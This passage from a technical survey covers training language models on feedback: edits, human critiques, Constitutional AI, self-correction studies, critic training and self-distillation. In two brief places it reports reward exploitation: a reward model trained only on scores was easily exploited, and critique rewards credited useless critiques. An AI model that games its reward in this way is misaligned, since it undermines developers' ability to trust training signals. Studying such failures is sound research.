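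The results for targets and pairs rest on an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns y into y′. The assumption is that

q(y′ | x, y)/q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x)/π*(y | x),

so if y′ is three times as probable as y under the ideal distribution, users turn y into y′ three times as readily as the reverse. Users must also have a probability of at least γ of turning any draft straight into the best answer. It follows that editing brings the distribution of answers closer to the ideal, leaving at most 1 − γ of the original distance. (Distance here is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers.)

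SFT on edits trains the model to reproduce users' edited answers, including any flaws they left. If the model starts at a distance of 0.5 from the ideal and edits remove at least 90% of that distance (γ = 0.9), training on unlimited edits is guaranteed to bring it within 0.05. If γ is 0.2, the guarantee is only 0.4, and more edits to the original model's answers can't improve it. Users can improve it by editing the retrained model's answers, because each new round of edits and training leaves at most 80% of the remaining distance.

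Preference pairs avoid this limit because the edited version only has to be better than the draft. Given two answers y and y′, either could be the model's draft and the other the edited version. Under the assumption about editing, the probability that y′ is the edited version is σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′))/τ). Ordinary reward models use the same formula, with reward in place of negative edit cost, so DPO can recover the ideal distribution from enough pairs even if γ is small. The number of pairs needed depends on how well the logged drafts and edits cover the differences between the models that training might produce.

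Learning from the cost needs no assumption about the direction of edits. It works best when the cost is a simple function of the text and the starting model writes nearly ideal answers fairly often.

The assumption is strong because it requires users to make answers worse some of the time, and in exactly the right proportion. A user who only improves drafts violates it, because q(y | x, y′) is then zero for any y worse than y′, while the ideal distribution still gives y some probability. The theory is useful for identifying which problems affect which signals, but its guarantees probably don't hold for real users.

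The experiments tested the first two signals but not reinforcement learning on the edit cost, which was hard to implement in the form the theory uses. The assistant, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, wrote summaries and emails based on articles. A larger model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights, simulated the user and had a hidden list of preferences for each kind of article, such as bullet points and brevity. A "strong" user edited the text to satisfy the whole list, while a "weak" user applied only some of the preferences each time. The training data contained 20,000 edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. In the test, a strong user edited 200 new answers. The table shows the average edit cost, where lower is better.

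| Training method | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft–edit pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT behaved as the theory predicts. On summaries, it nearly halved the edit cost when it learned from strong users and barely reduced it when it learned from weak ones. DPO did better than SFT with weak users, as the theory also predicts. But DPO on strong users' summaries made the model worse than no training, which the theory does not predict. Misra and colleagues noticed that models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and they had to trim the repetitions before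 measuring the edit cost. The theorems cover how much data a method needs, not this kind of failure.

Training on the sum of the SFT and DPO losses gave by far the best summaries, perhaps because SFT kept the model's text sensible while DPO pushed it beyond what weak users had written. The combination barely helped on emails from weak users. The last method trains all three models and chooses between them during use, usually picking the one whose text has needed the least editing but occasionally trying the others. It was never the best in any column, but its largest gap from the best result was smaller than any other method's. The pattern was much the same when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test.

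The main limitation is the simulated users, who always edit and always know what they want. In the framework of Misra and colleagues, an answer that the user leaves alone has a cost of zero. That is correct if the user is satisfied, but a real user may instead have given up and written the email by hand, and a log that records only edits would look the same in both cases.

### Human feedback on newer models

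*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), the closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiments, reports that annotators still provide useful feedback on newer models. Annotators read long answers by Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked boxes to give reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from the start of each answer to the end. This produced 277 revised answers through 1,303 edits.

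Four people judged the resulting models on 40 new prompts. CH-Wang and colleagues converted the judgements into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A 250-point lead means winning about 81% of the time.

| Training method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Annotators' preferences between two drafts | 1465 |
| Pairs of draft and first edit | 1525 |
| Pairs of draft and final rewrite | 1612 |
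| Pairs from every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

SFT on the refinements, the last step of ILF, did not improve the model here. The same refinements helped when training also included the drafts they came from. One likely reason is that training on pairs teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to write, whereas SFT treats changed and unchanged words alike. The dataset was also small, and the model had already been tuned extensively, unlike plain GPT-3 or CodeGen-Mono. The ratings are imprecise because there were only 263 human comparisons, but the untrained model is clearly rated below the best one, with a 95% interval of 71 to 305 points for the gap. The difference between the last two rows is well within the noise.

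Collecting feedback seems to have taken relatively little extra time in this study compared with the earlier ones. CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators took 455 seconds to compare two answers and mark up both, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a comparison alone. In the Reddit study, writing a comment took three times as long as making a comparison. The answers and their source documents were much longer here, so annotators probably spent most of their time reading, whether or not they marked up the answers. Somebody who has read an answer carefully can mark its faults quickly. But the annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to varied preferences rather than error, which is plausible because nobody had to mark every fault.

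Other recent projects use human feedback to train the critic or the reviser instead of the model that writes the first answer. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), separate groups of annotators commented on answers and edited them, with more than 7,000 people taking part across over 80 regions. The resulting models comment on answers and revise them at inference time. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) describes fine-tuning two small models on students' comments about programs. The models' comments became more accurate, even though some of the students' comments were wrong.

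None of these experiments compares human comments with those of a current frontier model, which some researchers now use in place of people. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to make the most of scarce expert feedback, with Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 playing the expert. Ye and Benton trained smaller models to write short stories and plans for alignment research, and used the expert's written judgements to train a reward model rather than to make refinements. Fine-tuning the reward model on the full judgements improved the research planner as much as having the expert score every answer, with a tenth as many expert judgements. In the story-writing experiment, a reward model trained only on the expert's scores was much easier to exploit. Detailed written feedback is therefore still more useful than a bare score, but the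 experiments didn't test whether a human would write it better than Claude.

Human feedback probably no longer beats model feedback on beginners' programming exercises. Chen and colleagues measured its advantage over a 2022 model that often approved of broken programs, and no experiment described here shows the same advantage over a newer model. The advantage is more likely to last where feedback expresses what a particular person wants. The simulated users of Misra and colleagues had preferences that the assistant could not work out from the task, and a better critic would not have known them either. Developers still need to learn these preferences from the people concerned, through their comments or edits.

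## Refinements made from critiques written by models

A language model can write a critique much faster and more cheaply than a person can, but the information available to the model limits the critique's quality. Another model may have facts and skills that the model being trained lacks. A model that criticises its own draft has only its weights, the text in front of it and random variation from sampling, so its critique can't reliably supply a fact missing from both the weights and the text.

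Self-feedback can still help, because a model doesn't use everything it has learned each time it writes a draft. In the exercise on the three lowest positive numbers, a model that overlooked the word "positive" might well catch it on a second reading. The request for a critique can also add information that the user's question lacked, such as a developer's instruction to look for dangerous advice. Using tests or a known answer to choose which revisions to keep adds information about what is right. Without this added information, SFT on self-revisions just trains the model to produce in one attempt what it can already produce by revising its draft.

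### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used self-feedback to make a chatbot less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, started from a model that RLHF had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Their guidance about harm consisted of 16 written principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples. The supervised stage goes like this:

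1. Give the helpful model a prompt designed to elicit a harmful answer, and sample a draft. In one example a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends a (fictitious) app for the purpose.
2. Draw one of the 16 principles at random. Each has a critique request and a revision request.
3. Add the critique request and sample a critique. In the example, the request is to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer, and the critique is that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
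4. Add the revision request and sample a revision. The new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
5. Treat the revision as the new draft and return to step 2, until there are four revisions.
6. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the revisions, leaving out the critiques.

People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 training answers. The paper's introduction describes training on only the final revisions, but its method section includes all four. To keep the new model useful, the researchers also trained it on the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 everyday prompts, with two answers per prompt. Unlike ILF, the procedure puts every revision into the training set instead of using an evaluator to choose between them.

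Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a reward model, which they call a preference model. The harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, while the helpfulness score fell. The researchers also read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were less obvious. They warn that the preference model is less well calibrated at high scores, so the case for a third or fourth revision is fairly weak. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness score, although the researchers expected it to make the revisions more varied.

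They then tried asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques improved the scores of small models' revisions but made hardly any difference for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. That model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. This would make sense if most of the useful information was in the revision request, which already listed the kinds of content to remove. Simply asking for a second attempt had also improved the Reddit summaries. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

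Crowdworkers judged the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful model that had written the drafts, but also less helpful. It was still more harmful than a model trained with human feedback about harm. The larger improvement came from a second stage, in which a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, a preference model learned from those comparisons, and reinforcement learning used the preference model's scores. The supervised stage mainly gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, where harmless answers were already common enough to reinforce.

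Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, and released a new version in January 2026. The new version relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, although it keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping to make bioweapons. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and to rank responses. Ranking responses resembles the second stage of the 2022 method. Synthetic data covers much more than revised drafts, so it is unclear how much of the original critique-and-revision procedure remains.

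### A replication with a small model

In *Constitution or Collapse*, Zhang (2025) repeated both stages with the open 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3. Zhang first tuned it to follow instructions, then had it answer harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset, criticise the answers under randomly drawn principles and revise them. This gave 10,000 examples for SFT. For the second stage, the resulting model answered each question twice and GPT-4o picked the less harmful answer. Zhang then trained the model on 5,000 of these pairs with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

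The model complied with 71% of a set of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and 42% after. Zhang describes this drop of 29 percentage points as a 40.8% reduction, which is relative to the starting rate. Helpfulness fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score dropped by one point.

The final model also sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day and offering further help. Zhang traced this to the revisions used for SFT, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis, and concluded that small models may not write well enough to improve themselves.

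The experiment can't establish that conclusion, because it included only one size of model. Zhang also tested only the final model, so the results don't separate the effect of the revisions from that of the later DPO. The second stage was not self-feedback, because GPT-4o made the choices. "Collapse" also usually refers to models that deteriorate when trained repeatedly on generated data, whereas this model seems to have copied a formatting fault after one round. A simple filter for repeated symbols might have prevented this, and Zhang recommends cleaning the revisions before training. The result supports checking refinements more strongly than it supports a minimum model size.

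### Starting with a stronger critic

A developer can also use a stronger model's critiques first and switch to self-feedback later. In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called Self-Refinement Tuning. They used Tulu 2, a family of instruction-tuned models built on Llama 2.

In the first stage, the smallest Tulu model wrote 25,000 drafts. GPT-4 Turbo listed each draft's weaknesses, suggested improvements, gave a score from 1 to 10 and wrote a refined version. After filtering, 22,000 examples remained. The researchers fine-tuned Tulu models of three sizes on the whole sequence of draft, feedback and refinement, so the loss was −log π(y₀, f, y₁ | x). This mostly teaches a model to criticise and revise, because the refinement comes after the draft and the feedback in the training text.

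In the second stage, each model drafted answers to new instructions, criticised them and revised them without help from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers filtered out revisions that the model scored below its draft, which left 63,000 pairs of drafts and revisions. They then used DPO to make the revisions more probable than the drafts. This is the stage that directly trains the model to give the revision as its first answer.

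| Model size and measure | Before | After GPT-4 Turbo's feedback | After self-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, average of four benchmarks | 50.7 | 54.4 | 53.4 |
| 13 billion, average of four benchmarks | 56.9 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| 70 billion, average of four benchmarks | 70.4 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
| 13 billion, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0% | 12.6% | 15.9% |
| 70 billion, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.6% | 20.2% | 25.8% |

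Most of the improvement came from the stronger model. Self-feedback improved the two larger models slightly but made the smallest one worse. It also made the smaller models less accurate critics. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores agreed with human preferences 74.4% of the time after the first stage but only 68.2% after the second, while the 70-billion-parameter model's agreement hardly changed. Mathematics scores barely improved at any model size. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the largest model went from 73.0% to 72.3% and then 73.9%.

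The win rates should be discounted somewhat. Hu and colleagues scored the answers after the trained models had revised them during the test, so the figures don't show how good the first answers had become. The largest model's answers also grew by about 70% in length. GPT-4 Turbo was the critic, the opponent and the judge, so any blind spots it had would have affected all three roles.

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained with and without the written feedback to measure its contribution. Before this training, the model beat GPT-3.5 in 78.9% of comparisons. Training on GPT-4 Turbo's refinements alone raised this to 84.2%, and training on the full sequence of draft, feedback and refinement raised it to 88.7%. When the feedback was removed from the sequence, the figure was 83.6%, so learning to revise without a critique was no better than imitating the refinements. In Constitutional AI,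 a large model could do without the critique, perhaps because the revision request already named the fault, whereas a Tulu model had to identify the fault in its draft itself.

Revising more than once didn't help much, even with the stronger critic. In a sample of 1,000, GPT-4 Turbo gave the drafts an average score of 5.42, its first refinements 6.93 and its second ones 7.04. Scores fell slightly after that. Hu and colleagues also found that it sometimes overrated a refinement when its own earlier feedback was in its context, so they had it score drafts and refinements separately. The same precaution would be sensible in ILF.

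Other projects use a stronger model to improve existing training data instead of revising the trained model's drafts. In *Reflection-Tuning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT criticise and rewrite the questions and answers in existing datasets. A model trained on the rewritten Alpaca dataset beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 77.0% of comparisons, against 26.5% for the original Alpaca model. However, the rewriting lengthened the dataset's average answer from 66 tokens to 377, and the new model was built on Llama 2 instead of the original Llama, so it is hard to tell how much the critiques contributed. In a follow-up, *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (2024), rewriting the answers helped more than rewriting the questions.

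*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) used the trained model's mistakes only to decide what to train it on next. It gave GPT-3.5 the questions that a small Llama 2 model had got wrong, together with the correct answers, and had it write similar examples. With 74 original GSM8K problems, this raised accuracy from 1.0% to 19.6%. With all 7,473 problems, accuracy rose only from 36.0% to 41.2%. The stronger model mainly contributed extra training examples, which matter most when there are few to begin with.

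### Errors that a model cannot detect

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask why a model that can correct its own answer didn't give the correct answer in the first place. They argue that the models of the time mostly could not judge whether their reasoning was right. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they stopped the process as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

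| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The correct answer helps so much because it prevents the model from spoiling answers that were already right. Suppose a model starts with accuracy a, fixes a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

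a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r,

which is an improvement only if (1 − a)r is greater than ab. Stopping when the answer is correct sets b to zero, so any successful fix is a gain. Without that help, the condition gets stricter as the model gets better. At GPT-4's 95.5%, a model that fixes half of its errors gains about 2.3 points, and it loses all of that if it spoils just 2.4% of its right answers.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the wording of the request. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find problems with their answers, which suggests that there are some. When they simply asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer, its GSM8K accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds, depending on the wording.

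Some earlier reports of successful self-correction used a first prompt that stated the task less clearly than the feedback request did. In one task, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback request clearly asked for all of them, so the revision included more. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%. Constitutional AI also adds its requirements after the draft. That would be a flaw in a test of self-correction, but it is useful for making training data, because the aim is a model that meets the requirements without having them in its prompt.

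For reasoning, the results imply that unfiltered self-revisions can make worse training data than the original drafts. Filtering them with tests or known answers keeps spoiled answers out of the training set. Wang and colleagues similarly kept only the critiques that proved correct. The objection applies less to harmful content. Huang and colleagues point out that models can judge whether an answer is inappropriate much better than they can find errors in their reasoning. Bai and colleagues tested this ability before relying on it. In an early set of 221 comparisons, models picked the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers more than 90% of the time.

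Later models seem better at correcting themselves in the middle of an answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' chains of reasoning and let them continue. A range of open models often recovered without help, including some without special training in long reasoning. But a planted error may be easier to catch than one the model made itself, because the model has already treated its own error as plausible.

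*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested how well models revise their answers to 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets them all. Models could revise up to four times. They received no feedback in the unguided version, but in the guided version they were told which requirements they had failed.

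| Model | First answer | After unguided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

These results appear to confirm the 2023 objection for the leading models of 2025, which could make almost any correction pointed out to them but found very few on their own. However, the guided feedback came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for grading, so the last column is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary critic could achieve.

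The checklist also makes unguided revision look worse than it may be. In a further test, the researchers showed models the full checklist without saying which requirements they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8% and the larger Llama 48.2%, so the models could evidently find many of their own faults once they knew the requirements. Without the checklist, they were in a similar position to a law student who rereads an essay and may not realise that it lacks a point the examiner wanted, which is a different sort of mistake from adding up the damages wrongly.

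Unguided revision did help some models on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected itself on competition mathematics but gained only 0.8 points on this benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 shows why models that reason at length before answering may benefit little from revision. It did most of its checking during the first attempt, and by later turns its reasoning was 69.7% shorter and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

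When a model critiques its own answers for training, it should have explicit criteria, which can be general, as in a constitution, or specific to a problem, as in a checklist. Either may be enough for the model to produce useful refinements of answers it could not have improved unaided.

### Training the critic

Developers can also train a model to write better critiques. The obvious reward is how much the reviser's answer improves. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, found that this reward can give useless critiques a high score, because a reviser may improve its answer without using the critique.

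Their alternative, TAIScore, is a score from 1 to 10 given by a judge that reads the prompt, draft, critique and revision together. The score depends on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that particular aspect improved. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques and the reviser revises the draft in response to each. Training makes critiques with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. The critic and the reviser were both copies of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss with 120 billion.

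The researchers compared different critiques of the same drafts on WritingBench, a test of creative and practical writing. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| What the reviser received | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| A request to revise, with no critique | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique by the untrained 120-billion model | 1.49 |
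| A critic trained on the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| A critic trained on the reviser's improvement | 2.11 |
| A critic trained on TAIScore | 2.78 |

Improvement alone is a noisy reward, because the reviser gained about a point with no critique at all (first row). The third row is the more important control, because its comments came from the best critic and had the right style but were about the wrong text. Specific criticism of the right text accounts for most of the gain in the last row.

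Surprisingly, a small critic beat one fifteen times its size, which Kim and colleagues attribute to how well the critic matched the reviser. In a separate test, larger critics wrote critiques that the judge rated higher, but these helped the same reviser only slightly more. Larger revisers made better use of the same critique. A critic trained for the 8-billion-parameter reviser also helped it more than critics trained for smaller revisers did. These results suggest that a critique's usefulness depends on whether the particular reviser can act on it.

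The small critic had a source of feedback besides itself, though, because the larger model judged its work and supplied its rewards. New information therefore came from the judge's scores instead of from written comments. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, chose the same best critique as the judge for 89.5% of 200 sampled prompts, which makes it less likely that the critic had merely learned one judge's biases.

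Kim and colleagues then trained the writing model itself, using DPO on pairs of drafts and preferred revisions. The score of its first answers rose from 72.33 to 75.41 with the untrained large critic and to 75.96 with the small trained one. The trained critic's advantage was much smaller here than in the direct comparison of revisions. One likely reason is that a judge had already discarded revisions that were no better than their drafts, which hides some of a weak critic's failures. Alternating between training the critic and training the writer raised the score to 76.72. These scores come from only one trained model per method. The difference between the critics was clearer to human readers, who preferred the model trained with the small critic on 35 of 50 prompts and the one trained with the large critic on 7.

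Tasks with known answers allow a simpler reward. Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, trained one model to fill in US tax forms and another to check each entry. The checker either stays silent or objects with an argument and evidence. If it objects, the first model drafts a revision and decides whether to use it. During training, the checker earns a reward for objecting to a wrong entry or staying silent about a right one, and the first model earns one for submitting the correct figure.

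Training reduced the share of entries with an error that the checker missed from 55.3% to 37.2%. Final accuracy improved less. With 8-billion-parameter models, the pair got 57% of test entries right, compared with 55% for the best method that trained only the form-filling model and 53% without training.

The breakdown of the 8-billion-parameter results explains the small gain. In 56% of entries, the first figure was correct and stayed unchanged. In 30%, the checker missed an error. In another 11%, it caught the error, but the proposed revision was also wrong and the first model rejected it. All other outcomes, including successful repairs, made up about 3%. The pair's accuracy therefore came almost entirely from correct first answers. Both models read the same records and rules, so even when the checker correctly flagged an error, the first model could still be unable to find the right figure.

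## Training a model towards its own answers after feedback

In the methods described so far, a person or a model writes each refinement, and training then uses the finished text as the target. In 2026 several groups of researchers developed on-policy self-distillation, which instead uses a self-teacher. This is the same model with feedback, such as an error message, in its prompt. After the model writes a draft and receives feedback, the self-teacher recomputes the probability of each token in the draft. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the feedback towards the self-teacher's.

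Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). They call the model without the feedback the "student".

### Scoring the draft a second time

In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, wrote `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because `range` stops just before its second number. The feedback was "Don't include n", with no corrected program. Adding this feedback to the prompt left the probability of most tokens in the model's answer about the same, but the probability fell sharply where the answer sets the end of the range.

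The numbers below are illustrative. They are the probabilities of the next token after `list(range(1, n`.

| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.8 |
| `)` | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.0 |
| All others together | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.7 |

The last column is the token advantage,

A(v) = log [π(v | x, f, hₜ) / π(v | x, hₜ)],

where v is a possible next token, x is the prompt, f is the feedback and hₜ is the part of the draft before position t. The fall from 0.6 to 0.1 gives log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. The loss adds up the KL divergence from student to self-teacher over all positions in the draft:

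L = Σₜ KL(π(· | x, hₜ), stopgrad[π(· | x, f, hₜ)]).

At the position in the table, the divergence is 0.83, and reducing it moves probability from `+` to `)`. Positions where the student and the self-teacher agree add nothing to the loss. "Stopgrad" means training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues compare SDPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight programs pass their tests, every token in a passing program gets +0.75 and every token in a failing one gets −0.25, including those that were fine. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the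 model learns nothing. SDPO's update is also a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, but its advantages differ from token to token and don't require a successful attempt.

It is important to score alternatives as well as the token the student chose. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that penalising a token does not identify its replacement. If the update penalised only `+`, it would raise the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probability, whether or not they were right. SDPO therefore compares the 100 tokens with the highest probability under the student at each position. A correct token with very low probability will still gain probability slowly, because this direction of the KL divergence weights each token by the student's own probability.

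SDPO needs little compute for each draft, because computing the probabilities of an existing text is much faster than generating a new one. But unlike ILF, it has no selection step, so misleading feedback directly distorts the training target.

The self-teacher shares the student's weights, so the training target also changes as the student learns. One comparison measured the best accuracy within 90 training steps on a programming benchmark. A self-teacher that changed along with the student reached 36.1%, and its training eventually broke down. A self-teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%, and two that changed more slowly than the student reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

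### SDPO's results and a replication

Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. To separate the effect of the feedback from that of the token-level advantages, the researchers also tested a version of SDPO that gave every token in a draft the draft's average advantage. This version still beat GRPO, but by less than the full method did, so both the feedback and the token-level advantages contributed.

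They also ran SFT on programs that the self-teacher wrote and that passed the tests, which is close to ILF. This reached only 42.7% and required twice as many generations. It is the most direct comparison between written refinements and the new method, which performed clearly better.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. It was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on an older Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. This makes sense, because a model that can't use feedback in its prompt is a poor self-teacher.

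SDPO can also work when the only feedback is a score. If one attempt at a problem succeeds, the self-teacher reads it while scoring the failed attempts. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on five tasks, which covered science questions and choosing the right software tool. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten comparisons, but about 70% of its total lead came from one of them, Olmo 3 on chemistry.

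A more serious weakness of the programming result is that SDPO was trained and tested on the same problems, as Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026). Half of each problem's test cases were hidden during training, so the final score involved new tests but no new problems. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half, trained on one half and tested on both. The table shows the change in accuracy after 200 training steps, in percentage points.

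| Model | SDPO, same problems with hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO made the models much better at the problems they had trained on and slightly to considerably worse at new ones. On the training problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO for the two Qwen models at 80 steps, where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it after about 160. The models trained on only half of LiveCodeBench v6, and so little data encourages memorisation, but GRPO had the same data and still improved on new problems. The 48.8% therefore measures how fast SDPO learns particular problems and is not evidence of better programming in general.

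The original science and tool experiments did keep training and test questions separate, and in that setting Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO and GRPO performed about equally well within a subject. But training on one subject with SDPO lowered scores in others. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDPO raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but cut its materials science score from 59.0% to 36.0%. GRPO raised the chemistry score to 68.9% and the materials science score to 62.3%. Hübotter and colleagues had reported less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they measured forgetting on general tests of knowledge, writing and following instructions.

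Memorising a problem is useful when the goal is to solve that particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one hard problem at a time, updating the weights after each batch of failed attempts. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for keeping the feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt. The self-teacher could not solve most of the hard problems at the start, so its corrections must have been useful before it could write a working program.

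### Training on second attempts

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, take a route between ILF and SDPO. The model writes a draft, a judge criticises it and the model writes a second attempt y₁. Training then changes the probability of the second attempt as a first answer, in the direction

A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x), with A = R(x, y₁) − b,

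where ∇ marks the gradient with respect to the model's weights, R is the reward and b is the average reward of the first attempts.

The baseline b is the average reward of the first attempts, whereas GRPO would normally use the average of the second attempts. Suppose 30% of first attempts and 95% of second attempts are correct. A correct second attempt then has an advantage of 0.7 and a wrong one has −0.3. With GRPO's usual baseline, the advantage of a correct one would be only 0.05. In a group of eight, all the second attempts would be correct about two thirds of the time, and the update would then be zero although most first attempts were still wrong. With the first attempts as the baseline, the training signal shrinks only as the first attempts improve.

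Song and colleagues show that SFT on successful refinements, as in ILF, is the special case in which A is 1 for a correct second attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The model then learns nothing from wrong attempts, and in their experiments this version did worse than those with a baseline. They also tried importance weights to correct for the critique in the prompt. These weights vary so much over a long answer that training became unstable, and leaving them out gave better results. This is some practical support for ILF's omission of its own importance weights.

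The method beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Standard reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second attempt but hardly changed the first, so the model had learned to use critiques but still depended on them.

### Learning to revise first

A small model may be a poor self-teacher because it is a poor reviser. He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, deal with this by training revision first. Their method needs no critique or worked solution, only a check of the final answer. The first phase goes like this:

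1. The model writes a draft, and the trainers check its final answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, they add the sentence "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." If it is right, they add "Let me rephrase the above solution."
3. The model continues from there with a revision, and the trainers keep it only if its answer is correct.
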